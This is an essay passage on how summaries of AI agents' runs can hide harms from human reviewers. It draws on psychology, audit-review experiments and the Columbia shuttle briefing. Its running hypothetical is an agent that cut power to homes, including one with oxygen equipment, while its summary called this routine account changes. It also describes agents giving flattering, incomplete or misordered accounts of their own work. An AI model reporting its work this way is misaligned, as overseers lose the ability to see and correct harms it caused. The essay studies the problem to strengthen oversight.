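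"Securing the house" sounds better than "putting a key in the lock" because it gives the purpose of the action, and people usually have respectable purposes, as do most agents. The agent in the power cut was clearing overdue accounts, as the utility had asked. A summariser that describes an action by its purpose may therefore produce a flattering account without using euphemisms. However, people in the study rated only descriptions of harmless activities, so they were not judging wrongdoing.

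A published commentary defending construal level theory, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, criticises the replication for inattentive participants, faulty translations and weak or confusing ways of creating distance. It also reports a new study that did find an effect of time. Inattention can't be the whole explanation, because Calderon and colleagues got the same estimate of 0.08 for time after removing everyone who had failed a comprehension check. In another test of the theory, a team repeated 20 randomly selected studies with a total of 6,513 participants, and 19 failed to replicate, according to *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), an abstract from a SIPS conference on improving psychological research.

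Eyal and colleagues' findings are therefore not a good reason to expect abstract summaries to make reviewers stricter. The failed replications don't show that abstract summaries are safe either. Both groups in the moral experiments read the same stories with the same details and differed only in their frame of mind, whereas a summary changes the text that reviewers read.

Averages can also hide a change in what people pay attention to. In *Construal level and free will beliefs shape perceptions*, participants near to and far from a wrongdoer called Alex were equally harsh overall. But the two groups gave different weight to *distal intent*, which means the actor is thinking about the broader goal of an act rather than about carrying it out. Distal intent raised ratings of Alex's responsibility by an average of 1.83 points among far participants and 0.83 among near ones. If a study of summaries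 reported only average severity, it would miss a difference like this.

### A question about anyone, and a question about Bill

In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, the philosophers Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe (2007) asked undergraduates to imagine a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including every human decision. Some students then answered an abstract question about whether a person in that universe can be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 14% of them said yes. Others read about Bill, who lives in the same universe and burns down his house to kill his wife and three children so that he can be with his secretary. In this group, 72% said Bill was fully morally responsible.

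The two majorities can't both be right, because if Bill is responsible, then it is possible for someone to be responsible. People who accept a general principle may abandon it when they consider a specific case. An organisation that asks a supervisor to approve "clear overdue accounts by any permitted method" is asking an abstract question, and she might answer differently if asked about a home with oxygen equipment. Similarly, in Yan's study of permissions, people who set rules for broad categories blocked less overreach than people who judged each action.

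Nichols and Knobe suspected that emotion caused this result, so they ran a second experiment that used only concrete cases. Some students read about a man who rapes a stranger and others about a man who cheats on his taxes. In the universe where earlier events cause every decision, 64% held the rapist fully responsible but only 23% held the tax cheat responsible. In a universe where earlier events do not completely cause people's decisions, the figures were 95% and 89%.

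We can roughly calculate sensitivity from these four numbers if we assume that a lack of free choice is a valid excuse. Blaming someone who could have chosen otherwise then counts as a hit, and blaming someone who couldn't counts as a false alarm. Sensitivity (d′) is about 1.97 for the tax cheat and about 1.29 for the rapist, and the criterion is also much lower for the rapist. The more upsetting crime made students readier to blame and worse at taking the excuse into account. But philosophers disagree about whether determinism excuses anyone, and those who think it doesn't would say that the students judged the rapist more accurately.

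The experiment also varied the crime rather than the description of one crime. The role of emotion now looks smaller than Nichols and Knobe supposed. Adam Feltz and Florian Cova (2014) combined the studies on this question in *Moral responsibility and free will* and concluded that emotional reactions had little effect on people's judgements. The gap between the abstract question and the story about Bill therefore needs another explanation. Readers of a vivid murder may stop thinking about the strange universe in which it takes place. A striking detail could similarly distract a reviewer from a relevant one.

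### One child and many

In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) tested whether donors respond more to a person than to a number, as charities have long believed. They recruited 121 people at a university student centre in Pennsylvania. Each earned five dollars for filling in an unrelated survey, then received a letter inviting them to give some of it to Save the Children. One version of the letter gave facts about hunger in Africa, and the other had a picture and short description of a little girl. People who read the facts gave $1.17 on average, and people who read about the girl gave $2.83.

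Some participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. The lesson reduced what they gave after reading about the girl, to $1.36, but barely changed what they gave after reading the facts, which was $1.26. In a later study, Small and colleagues put the statistics beside the girl's story to see whether people would draw the lesson for themselves, and this also reduced giving. If the same happened in agent oversight, warning reviewers that vivid cases affect them more strongly might make them treat vivid and abstract reports alike by caring less about the vivid ones.

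Small and colleagues also describe earlier experiments that changed much less. In one, people gave more to house a needy family when the letter said the charity had already chosen the family than when it said the charity had not yet chosen one. Neither letter identified the family, so the donors who gave more knew nothing more about who needed help. In another, people were angrier at identified wrongdoers than at unidentified ones, and punished them more. That experiment is closer to a reviewer's job, because flagging a harm is more like deciding to punish someone than like giving to charity.

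The evidence for the widely known *identifiable victim effect* has not held up well. In 2016, Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 effects from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of only 0.05. The effect seemed dependable mainly in narrow circumstances, such as an appeal for money with a photograph of one poor child. Feldman, a co-author of later replications, wrote in a signed peer review that the three largest studies in the set found almost no effect. One of them, with 12,802 participants, had a correlation of 0.004.

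Small studies with striking results are more likely to be published, which inflates an average like Lee and Feeley's. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same studies with a correction for this, and the estimate fell to 0.002. They calculated that the data were about 15 times more likely if the effect did not exist than if it did. They also repeated the experiment with the little girl. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the attempt as a failure, with an estimated effect of zero and an upper limit of 0.3% of the variation in donations. Feldman calls it a conceptual replication, which tests the same idea without copying every part of the procedure. People holding five real dollar bills in a student centre may behave differently from participants in another setting.

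In a second classic study, Kogut and Ritov reported in 2005 that a single victim with a name and a face drew more distress and more money than a single unidentified one. According to FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*, a 2024 replication found no difference between the two in how willing people were to contribute.

The charity experiments failed to replicate, so there is little reason to think that a summary of the power cut would work better if it named the person with the oxygen equipment. This reasoning doesn't extend to mentioning that the person needs electricity. The experiments varied how personal a known harm seemed. Readers of either letter knew that children were hungry, whereas a reader of "14 account status changes processed" doesn't know that anybody is in danger. The failure to replicate therefore has no bearing on whether people respond to a harm they would otherwise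 not have known about.

The choice of denominator can also change how large a harm looks. Small and colleagues describe research in which ten deaths in a community of 200 cause more concern than ten deaths in a population of millions. "14 of the 14 overdue households lost power" and "14 of the utility's 600,000 customers lost power" could describe the same run. The second version is concrete, but it might make the power cut seem trivial.

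### Photographs of the body

Courts face a version of this problem, because a judge may exclude a gruesome photograph if it would prejudice the jury more than inform it. David Bright and Jane Goodman-Delahunty (2006), in *Gruesome Evidence and Emotion*, gave 102 mock jurors written material from a murder trial. Some saw gruesome photographs, others neutral ones, and others none. The researchers also varied how gruesome the written evidence was.

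About 9% of jurors convicted when they saw no photographs, 38% when they saw neutral photographs and 41% when they saw gruesome ones. Jurors who saw the gruesome photographs were angrier at the defendant than those who saw none, and this anger partly explained why they found the prosecution's evidence stronger. But neutral photographs raised convictions almost as much, so blood and injuries can't account for most of the increase. Perhaps any photograph makes the prosecution's case seem stronger.

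The gruesome written evidence affected neither jurors' emotions nor their verdicts. This is the most relevant result for agent oversight, since reviewers mostly read text. It gives reason to doubt that a more graphic summary of what happened to a customer would make reviewers more vigilant. Photographs are a closer comparison for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because reviewers may see screenshots of the agents' actions.

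Other experiments also found that photographs can affect verdicts, but their results differ on which photographs do. Kevin Douglas, David Lyon and James Ogloff (1997) found that photographs of a murder victim roughly doubled the chance of a guilty verdict, whether they were in colour or in black and white. In Jessica Salerno's *Seeing Red* (2017), gruesome photographs increased convictions only in colour, by provoking disgust. Black-and-white prints show nearly the same injuries, so the extra convictions in Salerno's experiment came more from emotion than from the evidence in the pictures. Rebecca Grady and colleagues (2018) combined this research in *Impact of Gruesome Photographic Evidence on Legal Decisions* and found a small average effect. The jump from 9% to 41%, in groups of about 34 people, is therefore probably larger than the effect on a typical jury.

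These experiments don't establish whether the photographs made jurors more accurate. Each compared verdicts on a single case with no known right answer, and more convictions mean more accurate verdicts only if the defendant was guilty. To test accuracy, researchers would have to show the same kind of photograph in a strong case and a weak one, and check whether convictions rose only in the strong case.

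A photograph of a body can show how somebody died but seldom who killed them. If the killer's identity is in dispute, the extra convictions would mostly reflect a lower threshold for convicting, which would apply to innocent defendants too. Suppose 2% of jurors would convict an innocent defendant without photographs. On the bell-curve model described earlier, a drop in the threshold large enough to raise convictions in a guilty defendant's case from 9% to 41% would raise that 2% to about 18%.

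### Better judgement or more suspicion

Gong and Medin found that "how" questions made bad acts seem worse and good acts seem better. This is the closest these experiments come to showing that concreteness helps people tell good acts from bad ones, because greater suspicion alone would have made both seem worse. But different students judged the good acts and the bad ones, on different scales, and none had to find a harmful act among routine ones. Žeželj and Jokić repeated the "how" experiment with only bad acts.

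The photographs and the charity appeals are better evidence about willingness to act, because they changed how strongly people responded to a murder or a famine that everyone already knew about. If these effects are real, they look like shifts in the criterion, and the replications suggest that the effect of naming a victim is close to zero. A safety team that wanted its reviewers to flag more could get the same result by telling them to do so, and either method would produce more false alarms.

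Facts, by contrast, are useful regardless of any psychological theory. If "changed the status of 14 overdue accounts" can mean either disconnections or payment plans, a reviewer who has only the summary can't do better than chance at telling them apart. Greater suspicion only makes her flag more of both, so d′ stays at zero. Writing "cut power to" or "set up payment plans for" lets her see which one happened, even if she feels nothing about either.

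Whether the reviewer then reacts strongly enough is a separate problem, and vivid writing seems to help little with it. A detail is useful if it would differ between a harmful run and a harmless one. The address at 12 Alder Court makes the power cut more concrete, but every household has an address. The line about home oxygen equipment is just as dry, but it distinguishes an ordinary disconnection from one that could kill somebody.

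## Audit reviewers who read a memo in place of the working papers

Auditors resemble an agent's supervisor more than the students and online workers in the earlier experiments did, because they routinely judge whether work was sound by reading an account written by the person who did it.

An audit firm checks whether a company's financial statements are right. Kent, Arnold and Schmee describe the usual sequence. Junior staff carry out a test, such as comparing a sample of invoices with the ledger, then record the evidence in working papers and reach a conclusion. A senior reviews the papers and sends them to a manager, and partners make the final decisions. On a harder question, such as whether the client's biggest customer will ever pay its debts, the senior often writes a memo giving a conclusion and the reasons for it. Kent and colleagues concluded that the format of these communications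 can influence partners' decisions about risk.

The memo is like the summary of an agent's run, and the working papers are roughly like the trajectory. But the working papers contain only what an auditor chose to write down about the client's records, so a partner who reads only the memo is reading a summary of an already selective account.

### What a senior remembers to file

*Evidence, Memory, and Causal Order in a Complex Audit Decision Task* (1998) reproduced part of this sequence in two experiments. A senior decided whether there was substantial doubt that a client could stay in business, then documented the evidence. A partner made the final decision from the senior's file. Seniors' decisions biased which evidence they recognised afterwards, and the order in which they arranged the evidence affected what partners decided. *The effect of audit seniors' decisions on working paper documentation*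 (Ricchiute, 1999) also examined how a senior's decision affects the working papers and then the partner.

An omission therefore doesn't have to be deliberate. A senior who has decided the client is healthy may leave out a warning sign because he no longer remembers it as part of the evidence, and the partner has no way of knowing it is missing. The same could happen whenever the person or system that made a decision also writes the record of it, as when AI agents report on their own work.

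Reordering differs from omission, abstraction and relabeling because the partner still gets every fact, however the senior arranges them. A summary of the power cut could mention the home oxygen equipment in its first line or after three lines about the cleared accounts, and both versions would pass a check for completeness.

### More evidence, milder ratings

Agoglia, Kida and Hanno (2003) found in *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos on the Judgments of Audit Reviewees* that a fuller memo can be less safe than a short one. They gave auditors a case based on a real client that had suffered a fraud, and asked them to judge its control environment, meaning the attitudes, oversight and division of duties that should prevent fraud. Each auditor wrote one of three kinds of memo. A *supporting* memo gives evidence for the writer's conclusion. A *balanced* memo gives the important evidence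 on both sides, and a *component* memo does the same for each part of the control environment. Auditors who wrote component memos thought the company was better protected against fraud than the other auditors did. The kind of memo also affected the judgements of auditors who reviewed the work.

In *The Effect of Fraud Assessment Documentation Structure on Auditors' Ability to Identify Control Weaknesses*, Agoglia, Beaudoin and Tsakumis gave an updated version of the case to 108 auditors from large international firms. Half were preparers, mostly seniors with about four years' experience, and half were reviewers, mostly managers with almost nine. Each preparer read 126 items of evidence about the company, wrote a memo and rated ten risk factors from 1 (highly likely to be a problem) to 10 (highly unlikely). Two people from the real audit had classified four of these factors as serious weaknesses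 and six as strengths, and three audit partners had confirmed the list. One of the weaknesses was that the company hadn't properly divided key duties among its staff. Each reviewer then received the same 126 items, along with one preparer's memo and ratings, and rated the factors again.

| Kind of memo (18 pairs each) | Items in memo | Favourable items | Preparers on weaknesses | Preparers on strengths | Reviewers on weaknesses |
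|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 21.0 | 7.9 | 3.89 | 6.89 | 4.04 |
| Balanced | 27.9 | 14.6 | 3.94 | 7.43 | 3.92 |
| Component | 51.9 | 33.4 | 5.61 | 7.28 | 4.60 |

Preparers who wrote component memos saw the weaknesses as much less of a problem, even though they had listed more unfavourable items than anyone else. Subtracting the favourable items leaves about 18 unfavourable ones in the average component memo and about 13 in each of the others. But the component memos also contained far more favourable items, and Agoglia and colleagues think that each warning counted for less in a longer list.

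The three groups rated the strengths about equally. If the groups with supporting and balanced memos had simply been more suspicious, they would have rated the strengths lower too. The average ratings of strengths and weaknesses differed by 3.0 points with supporting memos, 3.5 with balanced ones and only 1.7 with component ones. In signal-detection terms, the component memo reduced sensitivity, meaning that reviewers were less able to tell strengths from weaknesses. Few of the experiments on wording or vividness could have shown this effect.

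A summary template with a heading for every stage of an agent's run could encourage the same padding. A summary of the power cut might list the accounts read, the balances confirmed, the commands that succeeded and the final check, mention the oxygen equipment somewhere in the middle, and still sound reassuring. However, the clearest effect in this experiment was on the people who wrote the memos, and they had read all the evidence.

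The supporting memos were one-sided by design, yet their writers judged the weaknesses just as well as the writers of balanced memos did. This is probably because most had reached the right conclusion, since more than half of the items in their memos were unfavourable. A one-sided memo from a senior who thought the company was sound would presumably have been much less useful.

Reviewers corrected for much of the problem. Those who received component memos rated the weaknesses at 4.60 on average, about a point lower than their preparers had. The remaining differences between the three groups of reviewers could easily be due to chance, but with 18 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a real difference.

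Experience seems to have made the correction possible. When Agoglia and colleagues split the reviewers of component memos by their experience with this kind of assessment, the less experienced half averaged 5.03, closer to the preparers' ratings, and the more experienced half averaged 3.79. Each half had only about nine people, who had rated their own experience, but a regression using all 54 reviewers showed the same pattern. The more experienced reviewers of component memos were also closer to the partners' ratings. But those comparisons covered only the four weaknesses, so a reviewer who rated everything harshly would also have looked accurate.

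All the reviewers had the underlying evidence, so experience helped people who could check the memo against it. An experienced supervisor with only a summary might suspect that it was incomplete, but she could not know from experience that one of the 14 homes had oxygen equipment.

### When reviewers discount a memo

Reviewers can also notice a slant in the memo itself. Tan and Yip-Ow (2001), in *Are Reviewers' Judgements Influenced by Memo Structure and Conclusions Documented in Audit Workpapers?*, had auditors review a memo whose preparer had supposedly concluded either that the client's major customer would pay what it owed or that it wouldn't. The memo either set out the evidence neutrally or emphasized the evidence that fitted the conclusion and played down the rest. Reviewers relied less on the preparer's conclusion when the memo was slanted.

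The auditors picked up signs of slant in the slanted memos, which is reassuring, and they trusted the neutral memo more, much as readers in Walker and colleagues' political experiments trusted neutral wording. The auditors were probably right to trust it, because it did treat the evidence evenly. But neutral memos still call for care, because a summariser that drops the worst fact and reports everything else in a flat tone gives a reader none of those signs.

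Auditors call this kind of tailoring *stylization*, which includes writing papers to suit whoever will review them. It appears to be common. Kindy and Udeh's survey of 56 auditors, *Perspectives about audit review notes*, found that reviewers' comments most often concerned the reviewers' own preferences and style. *A field-based analysis of audit workpaper review* (2005) found strong evidence that auditors tailored papers for their reviewers, but weaker evidence that they realised their own juniors were doing the same to them.

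Expecting stylization doesn't reliably help reviewers catch errors. Tan and Trotman (2003), in *Reviewers' responses to anticipated stylization attempts by preparers of audit workpapers*, studied how well reviewers caught errors in the conclusion and in the documentation. They varied which kind of error the preparer had concentrated on avoiding, and compared reviewers of different ranks and with different sensitivity to stylization. Reviewers' expectations about what they would find sometimes helped and sometimes hindered them, depending on that sensitivity, so rank alone was a poor predictor of which errors a reviewer would catch. A person who has learned that an agent's summaries tend to exaggerate success might check every claim of success and pay less attention to what the agent did along the way.

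Telling reviewers about a preparer's bias can backfire. In a study by Vicky Hoffman and others, some reviewers learned how the preparer felt about the client's controller, the executive in charge of its accounts. The preparer had found the controller either "extremely pleasant" or "extremely unpleasant, arrogant and condescending", according to Bloomberg BNA's *Study Suggests Audit Reviews Can Absorb Biases of Auditors* (2015). Accounting Today's *Audit Reviews Don't Make Up for Personal Biases* reports that these reviewers relied on the preparer's conclusion more than they otherwise would have. Reviewers who didn't know how the preparer felt were not significantly influenced by the preparer's judgement and came closer to what the evidence supported.

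Perhaps reviewers treated the preparer's dislike of the controller as a clue that the controller was dishonest. Whatever the reason, this is evidence for a neutral tone, because reviewers who had the facts did better when they weren't told how the preparer felt.

### Reviewing from another office

Managers once reviewed working papers mostly at the client's premises, where they could question the person who wrote them. Electronic files and email let them review the papers from elsewhere. *Electronic versus face-to-face review* (Brazel, Agoglia and Hatfield, 2004) compared preparers who expected a face-to-face review with others who expected an electronic review or none. The face-to-face group felt more accountable, made better judgements and relied less on the previous year's papers, but worked less efficiently. The group expecting electronic review generally did no better than the group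 expecting no review.

In *The effects of audit review format on the quality of workpaper documentation and reviewer judgements*, Agoglia, Hatfield and Brazel (2007) matched preparers with reviewers to see whether the reviewers made up for poor documentation. Preparers who expected electronic review generally wrote poorer documentation, and their reviewers failed to recognise how poor it was and made worse judgements themselves. In the researchers' statistical model, the gap between how good the papers were and how good the reviewers thought they were explained the worse judgements.

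The second experiment is more relevant to agents. The preparers worked harder because they expected to face a manager, and it's not at all clear that an agent's work would improve in the same way. But reviewers of agents nearly always work electronically, and an incomplete record may look complete to someone who doesn't know what should be in it. Meeting the preparer might have revealed the gaps. A supervisor can question an agent too, but she has to check its answer as well.

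### What US auditors must keep and read

Audit regulators have tried to address some of these problems by setting rules for the record. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of listed companies. Its documentation standard, *AS 1215* (2004), requires working papers to contain enough information for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand what the team did, when, with what results and what it concluded. The papers must also show who did the work and who reviewed it. The summary "14 account status changes processed" would not meet this standard alone.

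Auditors must also identify what they inspected, for example by listing the cheque numbers in a sample or by describing the selection, such as every cheque over $10,000 in the October journal. An equivalent record of the power cut would list the 14 meter numbers or give the rule used to select them.

The standard requires auditors to keep information that contradicts their final conclusions and to document disagreements within the team about significant matters, so a file can't contain only the case for the team's opinion. But the duty covers only contrary information that the auditor has "identified" and that relates to a significant finding or issue. If a senior never recognised that a fact was important, or forgot it after making up his mind, he could leave it out without knowingly breaking the rule. An agent that treated the oxygen flag as an ordinary account note could omit it in the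 same way.

This system does include a summary, the *engagement completion document*, in which the team must list all significant findings and issues. The document can either contain everything a reader needs to understand them or refer to other papers that do. Together, the document and those papers must be specific enough for a reviewer to understand the issues thoroughly. When other offices or firms do part of the work, the office that issues the report must obtain their completion documents, all the supporting papers those documents refer to, and any significant contrary information. This helps prevent facts from disappearing as summaries move up a hierarchy, as they did before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

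Auditors must also assemble the full file within 14 days of releasing their report and keep it for seven years. After the assembly date, they may add papers if they record a name, date and reason, but they may not delete any. The amended text of *AS 1215*, which takes effect on December 15, 2026, keeps all of these duties.

A separate standard, the PCAOB's *AS 1220*, requires someone outside the team to review the audit. The reviewer is normally a partner and can't have led either of the client's previous two audits. They should talk to the team and evaluate its important judgements, including its response to fraud risks. They should also read the completion document, the financial statements and the draft audit report, and check whether the papers behind the important judgements support the team's conclusions. The standard doesn't require them to read the whole file. The firm can't release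 its report until the reviewer approves. The reviewer may approve only if they know of no significant deficiency, and someone who has read too little can easily meet that condition.

One safeguard against that is to record which documents the reviewer read, so that an inspector can see whether a reviewer who missed a problem had opened the relevant paper. A tool for reviewing agents could easily do the same by logging which parts of a trajectory each supervisor opened before approving it.

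It is less clear whether the outside review works. In the PCAOB's *Engagement Quality Review*, the regulator's staff found some evidence that audit quality improved after the standard took effect, but they note that their analysis doesn't show that the standard was the cause. Reviewers spent more time on their reviews, although the increase was very small compared with the total hours of an audit. O'Bannon (2023), in *PCAOB Report Highlights Rising Audit Deficiencies Related to Engagement Quality Reviews*, reports that inspectors criticised how 42% of the firms they inspected in 2022 handled these reviews, up from 37% in 2020. The rise may partly reflect which firms they inspected each year.

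### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

Auditors look for misstatements in accounts, and the reviewers in these experiments judged debts, controls and the quality of papers. Nobody asked them to judge how badly someone had been hurt. We can learn from the results about a supervisor who doesn't realise that 14 homes lost power, but very little about one who knows and considers it routine.

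Auditors also know the people whose work they review, or can find out about them. In *Coaching Today's Auditors*, reviewers identified more with preparers from their own local office and put more effort into developing them. They also coached preparers more when they expected to work with them again the next year. Reviewers who focused more on coaching were more likely to detect errors in the working papers. A supervisor has less reason to coach an agent and may read its work less closely as a result, though she can get used to how it writes summaries.

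Reviewers of AI agents may also find it hard to gain the experience that helped the auditors. A junior auditor gets comments from a manager, and regulators later inspect some of the files. Someone who approves forty agent summaries in a morning may never find out which ones left out a harm, so they could do the job for years without getting better at it.

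## The Columbia briefing slides

In January 2003, NASA managers faced a more urgent version of the audit partner's task when they had to decide whether the space shuttle Columbia could return safely, relying on short accounts of other people's analysis. They decided that it could, and on February 1 the shuttle broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere, killing all seven astronauts. The managers were judging a technical danger, not whether somebody had acted wrongly.

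About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle's left wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the foam broke through the heat-resistant panels on the wing's front edge. On re-entry, hot air got in through the hole and melted the wing's aluminium structure. Engineers noticed the strike on film the day after launch, but no camera had a clear view of it. The Debris Assessment Team, a group of engineers from NASA and its contractors, had until January 24 to estimate the damage.

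Analysts at Boeing used Crater, an equation that predicts how deep debris will cut into the tiles that protect the shuttle's underside. It predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had predicted more damage than occurred in tests with small projectiles, and because the equation ignores the tougher layer at the bottom of each tile. They assumed that the foam had not penetrated the tiles.

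### One slide, line by line

The engineers presented this reasoning in slides. The board printed an analysis of one slide by Edward Tufte, a Yale professor who studied how people present information. The table gives that slide's main wording in its original order. Level 1 is the title, and higher numbers are more deeply nested bullet points. "SOFI" is spray-on foam insulation.

| Level | Words on the slide | Meaning |
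|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration" | In tests, Crater predicted too much damage |
| 2 | "existing SOFI on tile test data" | Engineers looked again at tests of foam hitting tiles |
| 3 | "Crater overpredicted penetration of tile coating significantly" | The predictions for small pieces were too high |
| 4–6 | "200ft/sec for 3cu. In" | The speed at which a small piece breaks the coating |
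| 4 | "Significant energy is required" | Soft foam must hit hard to break the coating |
| 5 | "it is possible at sufficient mass and velocity" | A large, fast piece can do it |
| 4 | "once tile is penetrated SOFI can cause significant damage" | Foam that gets through the coating is dangerous |
| 5 | "Minor variations in total energy" | A slightly harder hit can do much more damage |
| 3 | "Flight condition is significantly outside of test database" | No test resembled what happened to Columbia |
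| 4 | "Volume of ramp is 1920cu in vs 3 cu in for test" | The foam was 640 times larger than the test pieces |

Engineers call a model conservative if it predicts more damage than actually occurs. The tests supported calling the model conservative only for small pieces, as the last two lines show, but a manager who reads "conservatism" in the title could easily conclude that the engineers had allowed a margin of safety. The slide also omits Crater's prediction of damage through the full depth of a tile, the result that made the question urgent. Tufte suggested the title "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" instead.

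The words "significant" and "significantly" appear five times. Tufte pointed out that their meaning ranges from a detectable difference in a calibration test to "an amount of damage so that everyone dies". A reader who saw the word in "overpredicted significantly" had no reason to take it more seriously in "significantly outside of test database".

The volumes on the last line are correct for the estimates the engineers had. Their larger estimate of the foam was 20 by 16 by 6 inches, or 1,920 cubic inches, which is 640 times the volume of the largest test block (3 by 1 by 1 inches). The board later put the foam at 20 by 10 by 6 inches, or 1,200 cubic inches, which is 400 times the test size. Crater uses length and diameter rather than volume. The analysts entered a diameter of 6 inches, but the equation's validated range stopped at 2. The same analysis can therefore be described as "three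 times too wide" or "640 times too large", and the first sounds much less alarming.

The slide contains a clue that the foam could have broken the tile's coating. Engineers estimated that the foam hit at about 750 feet per second, at an angle of less than 20 degrees. At an angle close to 20 degrees, its speed perpendicular to the tile would have been about 250 feet per second. According to the slide, 200 feet per second is enough for a piece of only 3 cubic inches to break the coating. To notice this, a manager would have had to find the angle elsewhere and do some trigonometry.

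The main problem with this slide was the order of its information, as in the experiments where the order of evidence in an audit file affected the partner's decision. The size comparison appears at the bottom. It is also hard to recognise, because the line calls the foam "ramp", after the part of the fuel tank it came from, and doesn't say that this is what hit the wing.

### From forty minutes to three

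At 7:00 on the morning of January 24, the engineers briefed Don McCormack, who managed the Mission Evaluation Room, the shuttle programme's engineering support group. So many colleagues came that some stood in the hallway. The engineers stressed aloud that they didn't know where the foam had hit and that Crater's test pieces were far smaller than the foam. People in the room could therefore learn about the size difference without reading the bottom line of a slide.

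The senior managers weren't in that briefing. An hour later, McCormack summarised it aloud for the Mission Management Team, chaired by Linda Ham, without showing the slides. The team based its discussion on that summary, though Tufte notes that the slides also circulated by email.

| Account on January 24 | Length | Foam compared with test pieces | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers' briefing | 40 minutes, with slides | Hundreds of times larger | Analysis shows no danger to the flight, but has large uncertainties |
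| McCormack's summary | About 3 minutes, no slides | Not mentioned | No danger found so far, "a lot of uncertainty", possible tile repairs |
| Mission Evaluation Room log | 2 sentences | Not mentioned | No apparent danger, repairs likely |
| Official minutes | Nothing on the strike | Not mentioned | None |

The board found that information generally gets "rolled-up", shortened and simplified as it moves up a hierarchy, and that weak warning signs can disappear. It also found that when people repeat a conclusion often enough, they may stop seeing any problem. Anthropic's misuse review also uses summaries made in two stages.

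All three kinds of change occurred as the information moved up to management. The most serious omission in McCormack's summary was the size comparison, which was the best reason to distrust the analysis. He did mention uncertainty about the size of the debris, where it hit and at what angle, but in such general terms that he could have been describing a routine margin of error. A manager who hears "a lot of uncertainty" can't tell whether an estimate might be off by a tenth or whether the method doesn't apply.

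The relabeling came mostly from Ham, who asked whether the damage would be "a turnaround issue only", meaning a repair job between flights. McCormack, who had just said that the shuttle might have lost an entire tile, agreed. The managers therefore heard the concrete description before they replaced it with a milder one.

The strike's classification also changed during the week. Engineers had first classed it as "out-of-family", or outside previous experience, which calls for a careful investigation. In log entries on January 20 and 21, it was compared to earlier strikes, and by January 22 a safety manager said he had heard it was "in-family", though nobody had measured the damage in the meantime.

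The briefing left out other facts too. The engineers considered adding a slide saying they wanted photographs of the wing, but dropped it after learning that managers had refused. They also concentrated on the tiles, although the foam had hit a panel of reinforced carbon-carbon, the material on the wing's front edge, so even a perfectly written slide about tile tests would have described the wrong part of the wing. A similar equation, based on tests with ice, had predicted that impacts steeper than 15 degrees would penetrate these panels, and in one of the team's scenarios the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees. The engineers judged that the foam wouldn't get through because it is less dense than ice. McCormack told the managers only that the engineers saw no issue if the foam had hit there.

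### Tufte's case against the slides

Tufte argues that the slide format itself contributed to these failures. Bullet points encourage sentence fragments and vague references, and six levels of hierarchy split up an argument that took only 11 simple sentences. The slide also has three different notations for cubic inches, which he took as a sign of careless work. The board agreed that a senior manager could easily read the slide without realising that lives were at risk, and criticised NASA for using slides in place of technical papers. In 2005, a second review group reached the same view of slides, according to Tufte's *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science and Better Techniques for Technical Reports*.

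Ralph Roe, a NASA manager, came to share part of this view. In a 2004 magazine article reprinted on the page of Tufte's *ET on Columbia Evidence (2003)*, he said that writing something out in long form adds rigour, and that a full report should always back up the slides. He thought executives would have been more likely to understand the danger from a detailed description. Roe had been one of the managers who saw no need for photographs, so he knew the decision at first hand, but blaming the format is also a comfortable explanation for anyone who took part.

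Other people blame the writers. In a discussion on Tufte's site, *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science* (2005), a reader called Will Judge objected that professionals also write long, repetitive reports with misleading executive summaries, and that the real problem is woolly thinking. Tufte mentions in the same discussion that the engineers had prepared the slides in two or three days. A report written in that time might have had the same reassuring title. But it would have had room for the reasoning, and an engineer who wrote "the foam was 640 times larger than anything we tested" would probably have noticed the problem.

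*Tufte and the Morton Thiokol Engineers on the Challenger* (2002) had already criticised Tufte's account of the earlier Challenger disaster for not establishing what the engineers knew or believed. For Columbia, emails show that the managers knew two days before the briefing that foam could be dangerous in principle. On January 22, Ham asked whether they could say that foam was too light to endanger a shuttle. Lambert Austin, the head of shuttle systems integration, answered "NO" and explained how foam damage could lead to the loss of part of the structure.

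### What managers had decided before the briefing

The order of events is the best argument against mainly blaming the slides. By the afternoon of January 17, before any analysis began, managers had agreed that the strike posed no safety problem. Engineers then made three requests for photographs of the shuttle in orbit, which the US military could have tried to take. Ham ended the effort on January 22, two days before anyone presented the slides. On January 23, a flight director told the crew by email that there was "absolutely no concern for entry".

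Foam had come off the tank on earlier flights without causing a disaster, which helps explain this confidence. Two flights before Columbia's, a piece had dented a cover on one of the booster rockets. Reviewers still let the next shuttle fly, and the subject didn't come up at Columbia's own readiness review. During the mission, Ham looked at the reasons for that earlier decision and called them "lousy". The managers had wrongly concluded from years of flights that foam strikes weren't dangerous, much as reviewers can wrongly come to trust summaries if they never find out which ones left out a harm.

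NASA was also under pressure to launch a major section of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004. If foam was a safety problem, the next shuttle flight would have to wait. According to the board, managers were concerned mostly about how the strike would affect the schedule, rather than the shuttle in orbit. Dunbar and Garud, in *Distributed Knowledge and Indeterminate Meaning*, are less accusing. They argue that the strike was hard to categorise because people were judging it by two standards, safety and keeping to schedule.

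Some managers also doubted that photographs would be useful. According to notes from January 22, Ham said that "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it". Managers required the need for photographs to be "mandatory", so the engineers had to prove the danger before they could get the pictures that might have shown it. In signal-detection terms, the managers had set a very high criterion. A clearer slide would have helped them judge how much to trust the analysis, but it would not by itself have reduced how much proof they demanded.

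The engineers told McCormack that their analysis didn't show a danger to the flight, and on January 27 a group of them confirmed that they agreed. The summary therefore passed on a mistaken conclusion without the best reason for doubting it, but it did not hide a harm that its writers had recognised. In the invented power cut, by contrast, anyone who opens the log can find the oxygen equipment there. Columbia is closer to a case in which an agent tests its own work badly, reports that the test passed, and mentions the test's limits only in the trajectory.

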